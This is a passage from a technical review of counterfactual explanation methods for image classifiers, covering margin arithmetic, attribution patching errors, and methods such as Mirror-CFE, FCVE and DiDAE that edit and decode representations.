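| Covering the centre of the flower | 4.42 | 0.37 |
| Tinting the background | 3.48 | 0.98 |
| Blurring the background | 2.83 | 0.74 |

Covering the centre had 1.27 times the effect of the tint and 1.56 times the effect of the blur. Dutta and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder responds more to the flower than to its surroundings, but they acknowledge that the edits differed in strength and area. Placing the same patch on the background would have been a closer control, since the encoder may be responding partly to the patch itself.

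They also did not report these lengths for the comparison encoders, so we cannot tell whether the added predictor changed the lengths. A linear classifier trained on the new encoder's representations reached 78.14% accuracy, against 77.55% for ordinary I-JEPA, a difference of six of the 1,020 validation images.

The lengths show that the representation changed, but not how much each edit changed the classifier's scores. Because the classifier is linear, that could have been calculated directly from its weights.

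### Why size is not importance

Suppose a classifier chooses between a source class s, which it gives the original image, and a target class t. The margin is the target score minus the source score, and the decision changes when it rises above zero. With a linear head, the offsets in the scores cancel when we compare two images. If w is the target class's weights minus the source class's weights, the margin therefore changes by exactly

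Δm = w·Δz

Take a representation with two entries and w = (3, 4).

| Δz | Length | Effect of first entry | Effect of second entry | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.15) | 0.25 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| (0.15, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

The two differences have the same length, but (0.2, −0.15) leaves the margin unchanged, while (0.15, 0.2) raises it by 1.25, the most a difference of that length can. Whether this changes the decision depends on the starting margin. A margin of −1 would rise to 0.25 and the classifier would switch to the target class, but a margin of −2 would only rise to −0.75, which is too low to switch. If there are other classes, one of them might also overtake the target.

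*VisionLogic* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to split a class score into contributions from individual features, each a weight times an activation. The separate products are useful here too, because they show effects that cancel in the total. In the first row of the table, both entries affect the margin even though the total is zero.

For a representation with 2,048 entries, a random difference typically changes the margin by only about 2% as much as the most effective difference of the same length, so random vectors are an easy control to beat. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly estimates that, in language models, 86% to 94% of a random change to the activations falls in directions that do not affect the output.

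Researchers who work on language models have developed stricter controls, which would also work for images. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes subtracting one real activation vector from another, with neither taken from the input under study. The resulting direction reflects the way real activations vary. *SteerCheck* (2026) starts from a set of paired differences, dᵢ, and averages them after randomly reversing some of their signs:

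(1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1

For the watermark, dᵢ would be the difference for the i-th pair of photographs. If adding a watermark has a consistent effect, averaging the dᵢ preserves it, while averaging them with random signs, as the control does, tends to cancel it. The cancellation is not always complete, and *SteerCheck* warns that the control may still point partly in the original direction.

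*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) shows how much the direction of a perturbation can matter. Adding steering vectors to language models' activations shifted their behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors made from shuffled labels or vectors chosen to disrupt the output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did.

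### At earlier layers, the product is an estimate

When further nonlinear layers follow, there is no fixed w. The gradient of the margin with respect to z can replace it, giving ∇m·Δz, but this is only a first-order estimate because the gradient can change between z and z′. Suppose a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. If its input rises from −0.1 to 0.4, its output rises by 0.4, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at −0.1 is zero.

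Most of the evidence about these errors comes from language models, where researchers use the estimate to find the components that matter for an answer. The exact method replaces one component's activation with its value from another input and reruns the rest of the network. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found only a weak relationship between the estimates and the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large on average.

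Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

½ Δzᵀ H Δz + a smaller remainder

where H holds the second derivatives of the output measure and describes how its gradient changes. Computing the first term and adding it to the estimate usually helps. For large differences, it is safer to divide Δz into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

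| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, identifying the indirect object in a sentence | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, same task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

In GPT-2, one component ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, so following up only the top 20 estimates would have missed it. The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. It therefore makes sense to use the estimate for a first pass and then measure the most important effects exactly.

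For a single pair of images, an exact measurement takes little compute. Transferring only part of the difference between z and z′ is informative, but replacing all of z with z′ is not, because the remaining layers of an ordinary feedforward classifier then produce its usual output for x′.

### Transferring part of a representation

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that replaces parts of one image's representation with parts of another's. The method runs an image of class c and a "distractor" image of class c′ through the network up to the last convolutional layer, which produces a grid of features for each image. It tries replacing each cell of the first grid with each cell of the second, runs the rest of the network on each result, and keeps the replacement that gives c′ the highest score. It repeats this search until the network's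 decision changes.

For bird photographs, the grid had 7 by 7 cells, so the first step compared 49 × 49 = 2,401 replacements. Changing the decision took 7.4 replacements on average when the second species was random and 5.3 when it was a similar one. For handwritten digits, the average was 2.67. The best cell to replace stayed the same 78% of the time across different photographs of the same second species, but only 42% of the time when the second species changed. The chosen location therefore depended on the second species as well as on the original bird.

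This experiment shows that the later layers used what had changed, because those layers produced the new decision. It is less clear what had changed, because a cell contains many features. The mixed grid may also be one that no real photograph would produce. Goyal and colleagues paste the corresponding image regions together for the viewer, but the network's new decision comes from the mixed grid. Some of the composites look odd, such as one in which the legs of one bird replace the head of another.

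Another experiment tested whether the highlighted regions could teach people to tell birds apart. Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning took part in short sessions, each with two species, nine training images and five test images. After a wrong answer in training, the students saw one of three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.09% |
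| A conventional heat map (GradCAM) | 74.29% |
| Counterfactual regions in both birds | 78.77% |

The advantage of counterfactuals over no explanation reached only the 87% confidence level, and their advantage over the heat map only 51%, so the study gives little reason to prefer counterfactuals to heat maps for teaching. The study also doesn't test faithfulness, because an explanation that pointed to the beak could help students even if the network had relied on something else.

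*Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann, 2021) studied networks that process an image in four steps and feed signals from later layers back to earlier ones. The networks had to recognise a digit or item of clothing surrounded by fragments of others. Simple linear classifiers could read the object's location, orientation and size from the recurrent signals to every layer. The signals therefore contained this information, but the network might not have been using it.

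To find out, the researchers made a copy of the image with one property changed, for example with the object at the bottom instead of the top. They recorded the signal that this copy sent to one layer at one step, and injected it into the network while it processed the original. Since any interference could lower accuracy, they also injected a control with its elements shuffled. They then calculated

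functional importance = (accuracy with control − accuracy with injected signal) / original accuracy

If the original accuracy were 80% and fell to 70% with the control and 50% with the signal from the altered image, the functional importance would be 0.25. A wrong location signal sent back to the input was particularly harmful at the third and fourth steps, when the network was also suppressing most of the clutter. Signals about location, orientation, size and category all mattered in the convolutional layers.

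By contrast, altering the recurrent signal in the last, fully connected layer had no functional effect, and removing the connection altogether did not reduce accuracy, even though the signal also contained information about all these properties. Information that is easy to read from a network's activations may therefore play no part in its decisions.

The main text describes the control as a rotated version of the perturbation, matched in size, but the appendix describes it as a shuffle of the injected signal's elements. Shuffling the whole signal keeps its length but usually moves it further from the original signal than the real perturbation did. That would make the control more harmful and the importance scores too low, so this error would not explain the positive results.

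### Comparing one image with a group

Sometimes there is no edited copy, only a group of other images to compare with. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, subtract the group's average representation, μ, from the image's representation z and calculate

w* = S⁻¹(z − μ)

The matrix S describes how much the group's representations vary. If an image differs from the average by the same amount in two independent features, and the group's variance is four times as large in the first, the first gets a quarter of the weight of the second. DiffCAM uses these weights to add up the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, which produces a heat map of what is unusual about the image.

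The reference group determines what the map highlights. With zeros as the reference group, the map for a handwritten 9 highlights the lower part that makes it unlike a 0. If a zero that the network misread is compared with ordinary zeros, the map highlights breaks in the loop or stray marks. Li and colleagues suspect that these caused the errors, but the map alone is not enough to confirm this, because neither w* nor the activation maps depend on the classifier's head. Replacing the head with random weights would leave the map unchanged.

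In another test, the researchers replaced the pixels ranked highest in each heat map with averages of their neighbours, then measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. DiffCAM performed about as well as established methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. This suggests that the highlighted regions matter, but it does not show that the classifier used the particular features in w*. On chest X-rays, DiffCAM matched the areas that experts had marked as pneumonia somewhat better than GradCAM did (0.492 against 0.467). This score measures only agreement with the experts, and a classifier could still rely on something outside those areas.

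Lai, Simnacher and Lippert (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Two-Sample Testing*, compare two groups, such as brain scans from people with and without cognitive impairment. They subtract one group's average representation from the other's, then shuffle the group labels many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Their encoder had learned to predict the volume of fluid-filled spaces in the brain, not impairment, but it could still represent the groups differently. Such a difference therefore need not come from a classifier that separates the groups.

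### Expressing a difference in directions

Δz is a list of 2,048 numbers, which is hard to interpret, so researchers try to describe it with a smaller number of meaningful directions. Bender, Kunz and colleagues write a representation as z ≈ z̄ + Ωc, where z̄ is the average representation, the columns of Ω are unit vectors for the directions, and c contains the amount of each direction present. The set of directions is called a dictionary. Subtracting two representations cancels the average and leaves Δz ≈ ΩΔc.

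With a linear head, each direction v contributes its coefficient times w·v to the change in margin. In the earlier example, w = (3, 4). Suppose the target class is "not blond", the direction for dark hair is (1, 0), and the direction for a beard is (0.6, 0.8). Then w·v is 3 for dark hair and 5 for a beard.

| Δz | Change in dark hair | Change in beard | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.15) | 0.3125 | −0.1875 | 0.94 − 0.94 = 0 |
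| (0.15, 0.2) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 + 1.25 = 1.25 |

The first edit darkens the hair and reduces the beard, and the effects cancel even though the classifier uses both. The second changes only the beard. Measuring these changes by the dot product of Δz with each direction would be misleading, because for the second edit (0.15, 0.2)·(1, 0) = 0.15 even though the hair did not become darker. This problem arises whenever directions are not at right angles. Any part of Δz that the dictionary fails to reproduce can also affect the margin, so the calculation should include it as a separate term.

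Named directions can be computed from text. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) run captions that mention a concept through the text encoder of CLIP, which represents text and images in the same space, and average the resulting vectors. They also fit a linear map from the classifier's representations to CLIP's. Applying this map to Δz, without the map's constant offset, would make Δz comparable with the named directions. But the map may lose details that the classifier uses and CLIP does not represent.

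Alternatively, an algorithm can learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each representation from a few of them. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, instead train on the differences between the representations of paired texts. The two texts in a pair may share most of their content, so fewer directions are needed to describe what changed.

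This method provably recovers the directions of the changing concepts, apart from their order and scale, if the representation depends linearly on the concepts, the concepts' directions are independent of one another, and the pairs are varied enough. In particular, two concepts must not always change together. If every edit that darkens the hair also adds a beard, it is impossible to tell from the differences which direction belongs to which concept.

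In tests on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the researchers scored how well the learned directions matched known concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. On simple texts with correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 and the best ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.58. On more realistic data about truthfulness, the scores were much closer, at 0.76 and 0.74 respectively.

An interpretable direction may have little influence on its own. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed individual learned features in an aircraft classifier and measured the effect against the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction. Suppressing a single feature never changed the predicted class, while blurring parts of the image had a much larger effect. The classifier's evidence may have been spread across many features, in which case an edit would have to change several together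 to reverse the decision.

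## Editing a network's own representation and decoding the edit

When a classifier has a linear head, the boundary between two classes is flat, so the smallest edit to z that reverses the decision can be computed directly from the weights, without a search. Turning the edited vector into an image is harder, because the vector may contain much less information than is needed to reconstruct one.

Two recent methods work this way but edit different representations. Mirror-CFE, which Chowdhury and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025, edits the input vector of the classifier's own head. DiDAE (disentangled diffusion autoencoders), which Bender, Kunz and colleagues described in full in October 2026, edits a representation from a separate pretrained encoder and connects it to the classifier with a fitted linear model.

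### Reflecting z across the boundary

As before, w is the target class's weights minus the source class's weights. Let b be the difference between their offsets, so that the margin is m(z) = w·z + b. Mirror-CFE treats the boundary, where the margin is zero, as a mirror. It moves z in a straight line towards its reflection:

z_k = z − 2k · m(z) · w / ‖w‖²

The step factor k runs from 0 to 1. At k = 0.5 the edited point lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it lies on the other side of the boundary, at the same distance as the original. As an example, we can take w = (3, 4), b = −10 and z = (1, 0.5).

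| k | Edited representation | Margin | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | (1, 0.5) | −5 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 (projection) | (1.6, 1.3) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | (1.72, 1.46) | +1 | 73% |
| 1 (reflection) | (2.2, 2.1) | +5 | 99.3% |

The projection is the closest point to z at which the two classes tie, at a distance of exactly 1. The reflection swaps the two classes' probabilities. A developer can also stop at a chosen confidence, for example at k = 0.54 for a probability of 60%. Chowdhury and colleagues count this choice of stopping points as diversity, but all these counterfactuals lie on one line, so they show different amounts of the same change.

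The formula above divides by ‖w‖², whereas the one Chowdhury and colleagues print divides by ‖w‖. Their version gives the projection and reflection only when w has length 1. In this example w has length 5, and their formula at k = 0.5 would give (4, 4.5), where the margin is already +20. Implementations should therefore use the squared length.

With more than two classes, a third class's score may overtake both the source and target scores during the edit. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore use a numerical optimiser to look for a point where these two scores have swapped and all others are unchanged.

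Neither calculation guarantees that an image could produce the edited vector. In a standard ResNet, the type of classifier they tested, the entries of z are averages of non-negative activations. An edit can make an entry negative, which no image could do.

### Training a decoder on a frozen classifier

Mirror-CFE trains a decoder G to turn representations into images, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. The training combines five losses, four of which are fairly standard:

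1. The classification loss compares two sets of probabilities, those that the head computes from z_k and those that the whole classifier gives the decoded image G(z_k). The decoded image has to match the intended confidence as well as the intended class.
2. The adversarial loss penalises images that a second network can distinguish from real ones.
3. The reconstruction loss, |x − G(F(x))|, penalises differences between a real image and its unedited reconstruction.
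4. The feature reconstruction loss, ‖z_k − F(G(z_k))‖, penalises decoded images whose representation differs from the edited one.

The first and fourth losses run the decoded image through the classifier during training. The decoder can therefore learn any pixel pattern that produces the right response, and faint noise may work just as well as a visible change. A conventional penalty on |x − G(z_k)| pushes the decoder toward noise, because noise is the smaller change. This is how the decoder came to produce the adversarial images described earlier.

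The fifth loss, the triangulation loss, replaces that penalty. It requires distances between images to be roughly in proportion to distances between representations. Let x_s be the original image, x_k the decoded counterfactual and x_t a real image of the target class. The aim is

|x_k − x_t| / |x_s − x_k| ≈ ‖z_k − z_t‖ / ‖z_s − z_k‖ = β

In the example, the reflection (2.2, 2.1) is at distance 2 from the original. If a real target image has the representation (2.2, 3.1), the reflection is at distance 1 from it, so β = 0.5. The decoded picture should differ from the original about twice as much as from the target image. If it differs from the target image by an average of 0.1 per pixel, it should differ from the original by about 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues allow 20% either way, so any difference from 0.16 to 0.24 incurs no penalty. The difference for a copy of the original with faint noise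 would be far below this range. A random image of the source class replaces x_t for points that have not yet crossed the boundary.

The proportion can only be approximate, because moving a face slightly to the left changes many pixels but may hardly affect z. In a test on images of clothing, the loss made less difference than its role in the method suggests. At the reflection point, the classifier assigned 97.1% of decoded images to the target class without the loss and 94.9% with it, although the main results give 99% for the same setting. However, the loss raised the share of images that kept the target class after blurring from 92.1% to 96.0%.

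### What the skip connections carry past z

This decoder worked on 28-by-28-pixel images of digits and clothing, but larger images came out blurred or artificial. Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that the classifier's final representation lacked the fine detail. Using another encoder would have defeated the purpose of the method, so they added skip connections, which carry features from earlier layers of the classifier directly to the decoder.

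Earlier layers retain textures, colours and edges, along with their positions. This is enough to redraw the original image even when z has changed, so Mirror-CFE has to edit these features too. A small network combines the features from each earlier layer with the edited features from the last one. A mask then determines where the decoder receives the combined features u and where it receives the original features f:

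f′ = (1 − M) f + M u

The mask M comes from class activation maps, which apply the head's weights at each position to show where the evidence for a class lies. The mask covers the regions with strong evidence for the source or target class and grows as k increases.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the parts of this design on portraits, with the aim of opening or closing the mouth.

| Features sent through the skip connections | Average pixel change | FID | Classified as the target |
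|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.07 | 4.20 | 3% |
| Edited features everywhere | 0.14 | 40.12 | 78% |
| Edited features inside the mask only | 0.08 | 8.97 | 94% |

When the decoder received the original features, the classifier nearly always gave the resulting picture the same label as before. The full version kept the person's identity and usually changed the decision, but much of the face and background came from early features that had never passed through z. These features belong to the classifier, so the explanation uses no second encoder. Even so, we can learn little about the edit from a part of the picture that stays the same. If a watermark lies outside the mask, for example, the decoder receives its original features regardless of how the edit changed z.

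The edited z doesn't determine where a change appears either, because this classifier obtains z by averaging the last grid of features over all positions. The editing network needs a whole grid, so Chowdhury and colleagues construct one by adding the same Δz to every cell. Adding four times as much to a quarter of the cells would have produced the same average, and so the same edited z. The mask and the decoder therefore largely determine where the change appears. The mask also limits which classifiers the method can explain, because the mask depends on this averaging step, which is rare in vision transformers.

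### How well Mirror-CFE works

In their main comparison, Chowdhury and colleagues used pairs of similar classes, such as the digits 4 and 9, coats and shirts, and two types of blood cell. They compared Mirror-CFE with REVISE and C3LT, which search a generative model's latent space, and with PGD (a standard adversarial attack on pixels), CEM (an optimisation method for contrastive explanations) and ExpGAN (a generator trained to cross decision boundaries). They report results for Mirror-CFE both where the classifier's decision first changes and at the full reflection.

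| Method | Validity: digits | Clothing | Blood cells | FID: digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 99% | 15.62 | 10.12 | 147.59 |
| REVISE | 2% | 19% | 11% | 1.96 | 5.65 | 98.39 |
| CEM | 3% | 10% | 14% | 2.71 | 13.77 | 31.30 |
| ExpGAN | 100% | 99% | 60% | 26.22 | 14.72 | 101.17 |
| C3LT | 100% | 100% | 99% | 8.95 | 11.55 | 96.03 |
| Mirror-CFE, first change | 100% | 99% | 99% | 3.25 | 2.80 | 86.02 |
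| Mirror-CFE, reflection | 100% | 99% | 99% | 3.20 | 4.40 | 132.93 |

Mirror-CFE matches the most successful methods on validity and has a much better FID on digits and clothing. On blood cells, its full reflections look less realistic than C3LT's images. REVISE's very low validity is surprising, because the method stops only when it crosses the boundary. Some of its images may have been so close to the boundary that they fell back across it.

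The first counterfactuals look best in the table, but many are not explanations a person could use. In the examples shown, the first counterfactuals for digits make small, sensible changes to the lines, and a T-shirt gains sleeves as it becomes a pullover. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the other clothing examples and the blood cell as adversarial. These images received the target label without a visible change to explain it. Such near-copies of real photographs easily achieve a low FID.

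More meaningful changes appeared as k approached 1, but the picture also moved further from the original. Chowdhury and colleagues present k as a useful control over how much the picture changes.

On the portraits, C3LT changed the decision every time and Mirror-CFE 94% of the time, but C3LT changed the pixels more than twice as much (0.21 against 0.08) and did not always preserve the person's identity. C3LT used a separate pretrained face generator, whereas Mirror-CFE could copy from the original image's early features.

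The method can also suggest why a classifier made a mistake. In one case, the classifier labelled a checked coat as a shirt. Moving the representation towards "coat" removed the checks from the decoded picture. Many shirts in the dataset have checks, so the pattern is a plausible cause of the error. A developer could test this by removing only the checks from the original photograph.

### What a decoder must invent

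An encoder maps many different images to nearly the same representation z. A decoder returns just one of them, so it has to fill in whatever z does not determine.

Suppose z contains no information about a watermark, and half of the training images with a given z have one. A decoder trained to minimise squared error will draw the average, a watermark at half strength. A decoder that generates varied, realistic images will include the watermark about half the time. The watermark is not evidence about the classifier in either case, although a viewer who compares the result with an original without a watermark could easily think it is.

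One way to find invented details is to decode the same representation several times with different random noise. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) does this with a diffusion decoder to examine the image encoder I-JEPA. It treats features that all the pictures share as information in the representation, and features that vary as information the representation lacks. This test is useful, but it can be wrong in both directions. The pictures may all have a plain background because every training image had one, or they may vary in a property that the representation contains but the decoder has not learned to use. Decoding the representation of a different image helps with the first problem, because if the plain background appears there too, it may have come from the decoder.

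Estimates of how much information a classifier discards depend on which layer researchers decode and what else they give the decoder. *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification* (2016) describes decoders for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and concludes that the network had lost almost nothing except the positions of details. The decoder that recovered shapes well from a late layer also received position information from the pooling layers, much as Mirror-CFE's decoder receives features from earlier layers. Without the position information, reconstructions from higher layers were blurry.

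A decoder has less to invent when it receives a grid of features than when it receives a single vector. The decoder in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) takes the whole grid from a frozen encoder. The decoder in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reconstructs 256-by-256-pixel images from just four vectors, called registers, which come from the general-purpose encoder DINOv2 and don't correspond to particular patches of the image. The paper's main examples were chosen after the results were seen, and the decoder was trained on ImageNet photographs, from which it could learn what scenes usually look like. The registers clearly contain a good deal of information about the overall scene, but it is hard to tell how much of a convincing picture they specify and how much the decoder fills in from its training.

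Editing makes this problem worse, because the decoder fills in the details again for z′ and may add something that was not part of the edit, such as the beard in the earlier portrait. Comparing the result with the unedited reconstruction does not separate these additions from the edit. Methods that need to preserve a particular photograph therefore give the decoder a second source of information about the original, such as the skip connections in Mirror-CFE.

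### Editing individual filters

*Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)* (Khan, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) edits the activations of filters in the classifier's last convolutional layer. Each filter responds to particular patterns. Given an image and a target class, a small trained model predicts which filters to strengthen and by how much. The method adds these amounts to the filters' activations and passes the result to a decoder that was trained only to reconstruct ordinary images from unedited activations.

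An earlier study by the same group provides the evidence that the filters matter. Disabling 31 to 44 of a classifier's 512 filters greatly reduced its ability to recognise one class, while overall accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen filters had little effect.

FCVE's pictures had a better FID than C3LT's on both digits (0.50 against 22.83) and clothing (2.02 against 62.31), but they were further from the originals. Khan and colleagues did not report how often the classifier assigned the decoded pictures to the target class. The edited activations may change the head's decision even if the decoded picture does not change the classifier's.

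In one set of examples, T-shirts gained long sleeves but lost their printed patterns. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that shape matters more than pattern for telling T-shirts from pullovers. The decoder could also have failed to reconstruct the patterns. If it loses them even without an edit, their disappearance is not evidence about the classifier.

### Editing one direction at a time

DiDAE changes a representation along one direction of a dictionary, so that each picture tests one property. It uses a frozen encoder Φ that already exists, such as CLIP. An edit changes one dictionary coefficient by δ and moves the representation along the corresponding direction v:

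z′ = z + δv

Bender, Kunz and colleagues obtain the directions in three ways, depending on what labels they have.

If the images have attribute labels, they use a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Let each row of Z be the representation of one image minus the average, and let S contain the labels. They look for directions Ω₁, all at right angles to one another, that make ZΩ₁ as close to S as possible. Their solution comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a matrix into rotations and a scaling:

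ZᵀS = UΣVᵀ, Ω₁ = UVᵀ

This choice maximises the total covariance between the coefficients and the labels. Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe it as the best least-squares fit, but that is guaranteed only if the representations vary equally in every direction or there are as many labels as dimensions. For portraits, they used two labels, blond hair and male.

Without labels, the method applies the SVD to Z itself to find the directions in which the representations vary most. On a synthetic dataset of squares, two of these directions matched the brightness of the square and of the background. Two others mixed horizontal and vertical position. The images vary about equally along both axes, so variance alone can't determine which pair of axes to use.

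The third option is a sparse autoencoder, which can have more directions than the representation has entries. For ImageNet, Bender, Kunz and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for CLIP's 768-entry representations. These directions can't all be at right angles, so moving along one may also change how strongly others appear to be present. In a test with several three-digit numbers in each image, switching off one direction's coefficient removed one number and left the others in place. They kept only pairs in which re-encoding confirmed that exactly the chosen coefficient had switched off, so the examples don't show how often an edit succeeds.

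### How far to move

A workshop version of *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) from January 2026 used fixed rules to set the step size. One reversed the sign of a coefficient. The other, for explaining a classifier, moved the representation along v until the classifier's estimated score had the same size and the opposite sign. The second rule is similar to Mirror-CFE's reflection, except that the movement must follow v. If v has little effect on the score, the required step is very large and may produce a representation unlike any the decoder was trained on.

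The later version takes the limits from data. For each direction, Bender, Kunz and colleagues record the smallest and largest coefficients in a validation set, and an edit moves the coefficient to one of these two values. On portraits, this gave clear changes without the unrealistic faces that large fixed steps produced. The limits apply to each coefficient separately, so a coefficient that is realistic on its own can still form an unlikely combination with the rest. A single unusual image in the validation set can also determine the limit used for every other image.

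To decide which way to move, DiDAE needs a link to the classifier. It fits a linear probe, P(z) = w·z + b, to imitate the classifier's margin from the representations that Φ produces. The probe is a distilled surrogate, and its w now consists of fitted weights, not the weights of the classifier's head. The step along v that would land exactly on the probe's boundary is

δ* = −P(z) / (w·v)

Suppose the probe has the same values as in the earlier example, w = (3, 4) and P(z) = −5, and the validation set allows a step of 1.5 in every direction.

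| Direction v | w·v | Distance to the boundary, δ* | Probe's score after a step of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1.67 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 1.25 | +1 |
| (0.6, 0.8), perpendicular to the boundary | 5 | 1 | +2.5 |

Only the second of the two dictionary directions crosses within the allowed step. Under the workshop rule, both would have crossed, with steps of 3.33 and 2.5. A direction with w·v = 0.1 would have had a step of 100.

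DiDAE uses δ* only as a test, and still moves the coefficient to the limit of its observed range. An edit that passes is a latent flip, meaning that it changes the probe's prediction but hasn't yet been shown to change the classifier's. With a large sparse dictionary, one coefficient often can't move far enough to cross the probe's decision boundary. DiDAE can then change two at once, lowering one to its minimum and raising the other to its maximum.

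### Decoding an edit of a particular photograph

DiDAE's decoder is a diffusion model that takes a representation as an additional input. During training, it receives a noisy image x_τ, the noise level τ and the original image's representation Φ(x), and learns to predict the noise ε that was added. The loss is

‖ε_θ(x_τ, τ, Φ(x)) − ε‖²

Here ε_θ is the decoder's prediction. Only the decoder's weights change, so it learns to render the representations that Φ already produces.

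If it started from random noise, this decoder would generate a new image that fits z′. To edit an existing photograph, DiDAE needs an inversion, a code from which the decoder reproduces that photograph with z unchanged. It then keeps the code, replaces z with z′ and decodes again. The code is meant to supply the pose, layout and texture, and z′ the edit. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this separation.

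A simple form of inversion, DDIM, runs the denoising process backwards from the photograph to noise. The steps are only approximate, so fine detail is lost on the way back. For their main results, Bender, Kunz and colleagues used "edit-friendly" DDPM inversion, which works as follows:

1. Make separate noisy copies of the photograph at every noise level.
2. For each pair of neighbouring levels, run the decoder's denoising step with the original z. Save the correction needed to get from its prediction to the next noisy copy.
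3. Start again from the noisiest copy, now with z′, and add the saved corrections at each step.

If z′ = z, the corrections reproduce the photograph exactly, apart from rounding errors. The saved corrections include an array the size of the decoder's working image for every step, so they can store details that z lacks and the decoder has not learned to generate. Perfect reconstruction is therefore weaker evidence here than it was for an ordinary autoencoder.

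Bender, Kunz and colleagues note that when the code contains nearly enough information to determine the picture by itself, editing z has little effect on the decoder's output. They can strengthen the effect of the edit or start from a less complete code, but the picture may then drift further from the original. Mirror-CFE had a similar problem when its skip connections passed on unedited features.

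Which inversion method worked better depended on the images. On portraits, DDPM inversion changed the classifier's decision in 53.0% of attempts, compared with 44.5% for DDIM. On the synthetic squares, DDIM was slightly ahead, at 55.2% to 50.5%. Many ImageNet edits were far from minimal, whether judged by the picture or by the object. For example, editing along a direction for rail tracks often rearranged the whole scene. Bender, Kunz and colleagues suspect this happens because ImageNet's classes contain many separate kinds of scene and the decoder has to jump between them, but they have not tested this.

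### Speed and success

DiDAE inverts each photograph once and decodes once per direction, without using gradients. Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared its speed with that of SCE (an earlier gradient-based method from Bender, Herrmann and colleagues), FastDiME (a faster gradient-based method) and DAE (a diffusion autoencoder with one edit direction per classifier). The table gives counterfactuals per second on one A100 graphics card.

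| Method | Synthetic squares | Portraits | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 57.1 | 15.6 | 1.07 |
| DiDAE | 47.8 | 14.3 | 0.35 |
| FastDiME | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| SCE | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DiDAE was about 2,400 times as fast as SCE on the squares, but only 17 times as fast on tissue images, where FastDiME was faster than DiDAE. DAE was the fastest throughout, though it never changed the classifier's decision on the squares. These comparisons exclude the time spent training the generative model, which all these methods need. Fitting DiDAE's dictionary and probe adds only seconds.

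About half of DiDAE's attempts on squares and portraits left the decision unchanged, while Mirror-CFE succeeded on 94% of its portraits. The tasks and classifiers differed, and Mirror-CFE trains its decoder specifically to produce images that the classifier assigns to the target class, whereas DiDAE does not. DiDAE's failures can also show what a classifier relies on. The portrait classifier had learned to use both hair colour and gender, so when one was changed, the other often still provided enough evidence for the original class. Bender, Kunz and colleagues compare the outcome in such cases to a coin toss.

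### What each method explains

Mirror-CFE explains the classifier's last layer. The head is linear and z is its actual input, so the effect of an edit on the scores is exact before decoding. The head's weights alone determine the direction of the edit, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary. Bender, Kunz and colleagues criticise methods that move in this direction because, when a classifier relies on several correlated attributes, its boundary mixes them and one edit changes them all.

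The criticism is fair if the aim is to find out what each attribute does. But if the classifier does combine those attributes, a picture that changes them all is a reasonable account of its shortest route to another decision. The shortest route can also leave out an attribute that matters. In the previous section's example, (1, 0) was the direction for dark hair and (0.6, 0.8) was the direction for a beard. The reflection moves z by (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly two units of beard and no change in hair. The picture would not show that darker hair also raises the margin, by 3 for every unit. An edit along (1, 0) would test the effect of hair directly.

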